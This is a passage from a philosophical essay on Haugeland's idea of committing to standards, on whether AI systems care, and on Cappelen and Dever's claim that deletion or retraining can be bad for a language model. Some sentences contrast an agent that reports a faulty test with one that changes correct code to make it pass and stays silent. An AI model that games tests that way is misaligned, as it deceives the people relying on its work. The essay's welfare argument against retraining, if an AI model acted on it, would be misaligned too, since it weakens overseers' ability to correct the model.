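*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains the alternative that Haugeland developed in *Having Thought* (1998). He thought that neither biology nor group agreement could account for being right about something independent of oneself. Groups can settle what counts as a dance step, but he saw "a fatal flaw" in any theory of objectivity that did not allow for everyone being wrong together.

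His favourite example was chess. A player needs what he called *mundane* skills, such as recognising a bishop and seeing which square it is on. She also needs *constitutive* skills to tell whether what she sees accords with the rules. Suppose she remembers that her only remaining bishop started on a light square, and now she sees it on a dark one. These observations conflict only because bishops move diagonally and so stay on squares of one colour. Something has gone wrong, and she may have misremembered, someone may have knocked the piece, or her opponent may have cheated.

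If she shrugs and plays on when something goes wrong, she isn't really playing chess. Haugeland wrote that taking a stand on a set of standards involves "a resolve not to stand for it" when things don't meet them. She has to find out what went wrong and fix it, or give up the game if she can't.

Ana's first sum has the same structure. Her answer conflicted with the result of her check only because subtraction undoes addition. She could have ignored the mismatch or decided that subtraction sometimes works differently, but she refused to do either and looked for the mistake. Her teacher gave her the rule and the method of checking, but only she could make that refusal. On Haugeland's view, this refusal makes a standard one's own, whether or not someone taught it.

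This account doesn't depend on the learner being made of living matter, and it applies to an agent with little adjustment. The agent that reports a conflict between the documentation and a faulty test has refused to let an inconsistency stand, unlike one that changes correct code to return 2 and moves on. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed some of this resolve when they dropped attractive claims, though their instructions gave them no way to give up the game.

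*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland lets constitutive standards prove unworkable but never false, since he holds that to change them is "to change the game itself". This is plausible for chess, but if every cat turned out to be a robot, people would say that they had been wrong about cats, not that there had never been any. Similarly, the pupils in Lakatos's dialogue corrected a theorem about polyhedra and did not switch to another subject. So someone committed to a standard must still be able to discover that they had the standard wrong.

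### Giving a damn

Haugeland did not think computers had this kind of commitment. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, summarises an earlier essay in which he complained that computers "don't give a damn". He meant that they have no sense of self, and so nothing that shame or embarrassment could damage.

He supported this with a story about a friend with a pet white rat. A dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. Very sheepishly, she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that to choose the right one, a translator must appreciate that the incident was embarrassing, which requires a sense of self.

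Today's language models would very probably choose the right word. Either they have the sense of self that Haugeland described, or the choice doesn't require it. The second seems likelier, because the models learned from a great many stories by people who had been embarrassed. In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland distinguished his criticism of early language programs from Searle's. He had pointed out that the programs failed and tried to explain why, whereas Searle claimed that they would have understood nothing even if they had worked beautifully. An explanation of failure is much weaker once later systems succeed. Haugeland's complaint may still be true of language models, but it now needs support from something other than mistakes in translation.

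### What apprentices stand to lose

An apprentice tailor who ruins good cloth may have to pay for it. Customers who hear about the mistake may ask for someone else, and if he keeps making such mistakes, his master may stop teaching him. He usually knows he could lose his livelihood, his reputation and his place in the trade, so he has good reason to take care.

Stakes also give a learner reason to please whoever judges the work. If a master tailor prefers lopsided trousers, the apprentice's prospects depend on making them lopsided. A trainee who fears for her job has more reason than a secure one to make a faulty `median` test pass and say nothing. An AI agent that needed its fees to keep running would have the same reason. Raising the stakes can therefore make a learner care more about winning approval and less about meeting the standard.

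People also keep to standards when they have little or nothing to lose. Ferguson recalculated the 528th digit of π although nobody's livelihood depended on it. The three-year-olds lost nothing when Max played the game wrongly, but they still protested. The boys with the marble run risked their own prizes to follow a rule they had made up.

If an interest in getting it right counts as a stake, then these people had one. Ferguson would presumably have been annoyed to publish a wrong digit. But that stake is just his caring about the digits, so it can't explain why he cared.

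### Reward, deletion and retraining

An agent's reward is only slightly like a wage. The model doesn't keep the reward, spend it or go without anything when it is low, and the `median` run had no reward at all.

Deletion and retraining are better candidates for something a language model could have at stake. Cappelen and Dever discuss them in reply to the objection that nothing is good or bad for a language model. The objection matters to them because some theories tie moral action to the possibility of blame, and blame to the possibility of harm. On those theories, if nothing can harm ChatGPT, it can't act morally.

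They reply that ChatGPT has a lasting goal of answering questions helpfully, and temporary goals such as winning a game against a user. How well a creature's life goes depends at least partly on whether it achieves its goals. So, they argue, things would go worse for ChatGPT if someone deleted it, trained it on misinformation, retrained it in ways that interfered with answering, or just asked it hopelessly confused questions.

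They consider three objections:

- **Nothing changes for the model when it fails.** They answer that a person's life can go better or worse after her death, as her projects succeed or fail, although nothing else changes for her.
- **The goals belong to the trainers.** They point out that a model can choose a goal, for instance whether to play a chess position to win or to lose. If someone objects that it chose only because a user asked, they reply that people seldom select their interests in the light of some further interest either.
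- **The moral consequences would be absurd.** Billions of copies of a model might outweigh all human beings. They answer that a model's wellbeing could be real but very slight.

The answer about death shows that wellbeing need not involve feeling anything at the time. But it depends on the person having cared about her projects while she was alive, and a sceptic doubts that ChatGPT ever cares about anything. Cappelen and Dever also asked Claude what it wanted, and its list included acknowledging and correcting its mistakes. This is weak evidence that it cares, because developers train models to describe themselves this way. And if retraining replaces the goal of answering well with another, it isn't clear that anyone is left whose goal has failed.

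Cappelen and Dever argue that a model has something to lose because it has goals. Enactivists hold the reverse, that a creature comes to have goals because it has something to lose. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, the stake can't be what makes a standard the agent's own, because the stake depends on the agent already having that standard. On their view, a wrong median is bad for the agent only if the agent was already aiming at the right one.

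### Correctness and caring

Having something at stake does not explain why an answer is correct. The right answer is 125 for a shopkeeper who would profit from a different one, for a bored pupil with nothing to lose, and for a machine. Enactivism cannot answer this objection unless it bases the standards of arithmetic on something other than survival, as Mojica and Bickhard both try to do.

Having something at stake helps explain why people care about correctness, mainly by explaining how they came to care. Many people start taking care over sums because a parent is pleased or a customer complains, and some continue when nobody is watching. By then the original stake may be gone. A shopkeeper keeps her norm of addition after she retires on a good pension, when mistakes in her sums no longer threaten her income, so a learner can own a norm without still having something at stake.

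Enactivists can still make a more modest claim, that only a creature with *something* to lose could come to care about anything, including sums. Every creature that people confidently describe as caring is alive and can die. This is some evidence for the claim, but it is limited, because these creatures also share other things, such as feelings and a long dependence on others, and any of these might be what caring requires. If the claim is true, the coding agent only imitates Ana's refusal to accept an inconsistency. If it is false, the agent's refusals count for as much as hers, provided that they are as persistent and that the agent keeps refusing when giving way would be easier.
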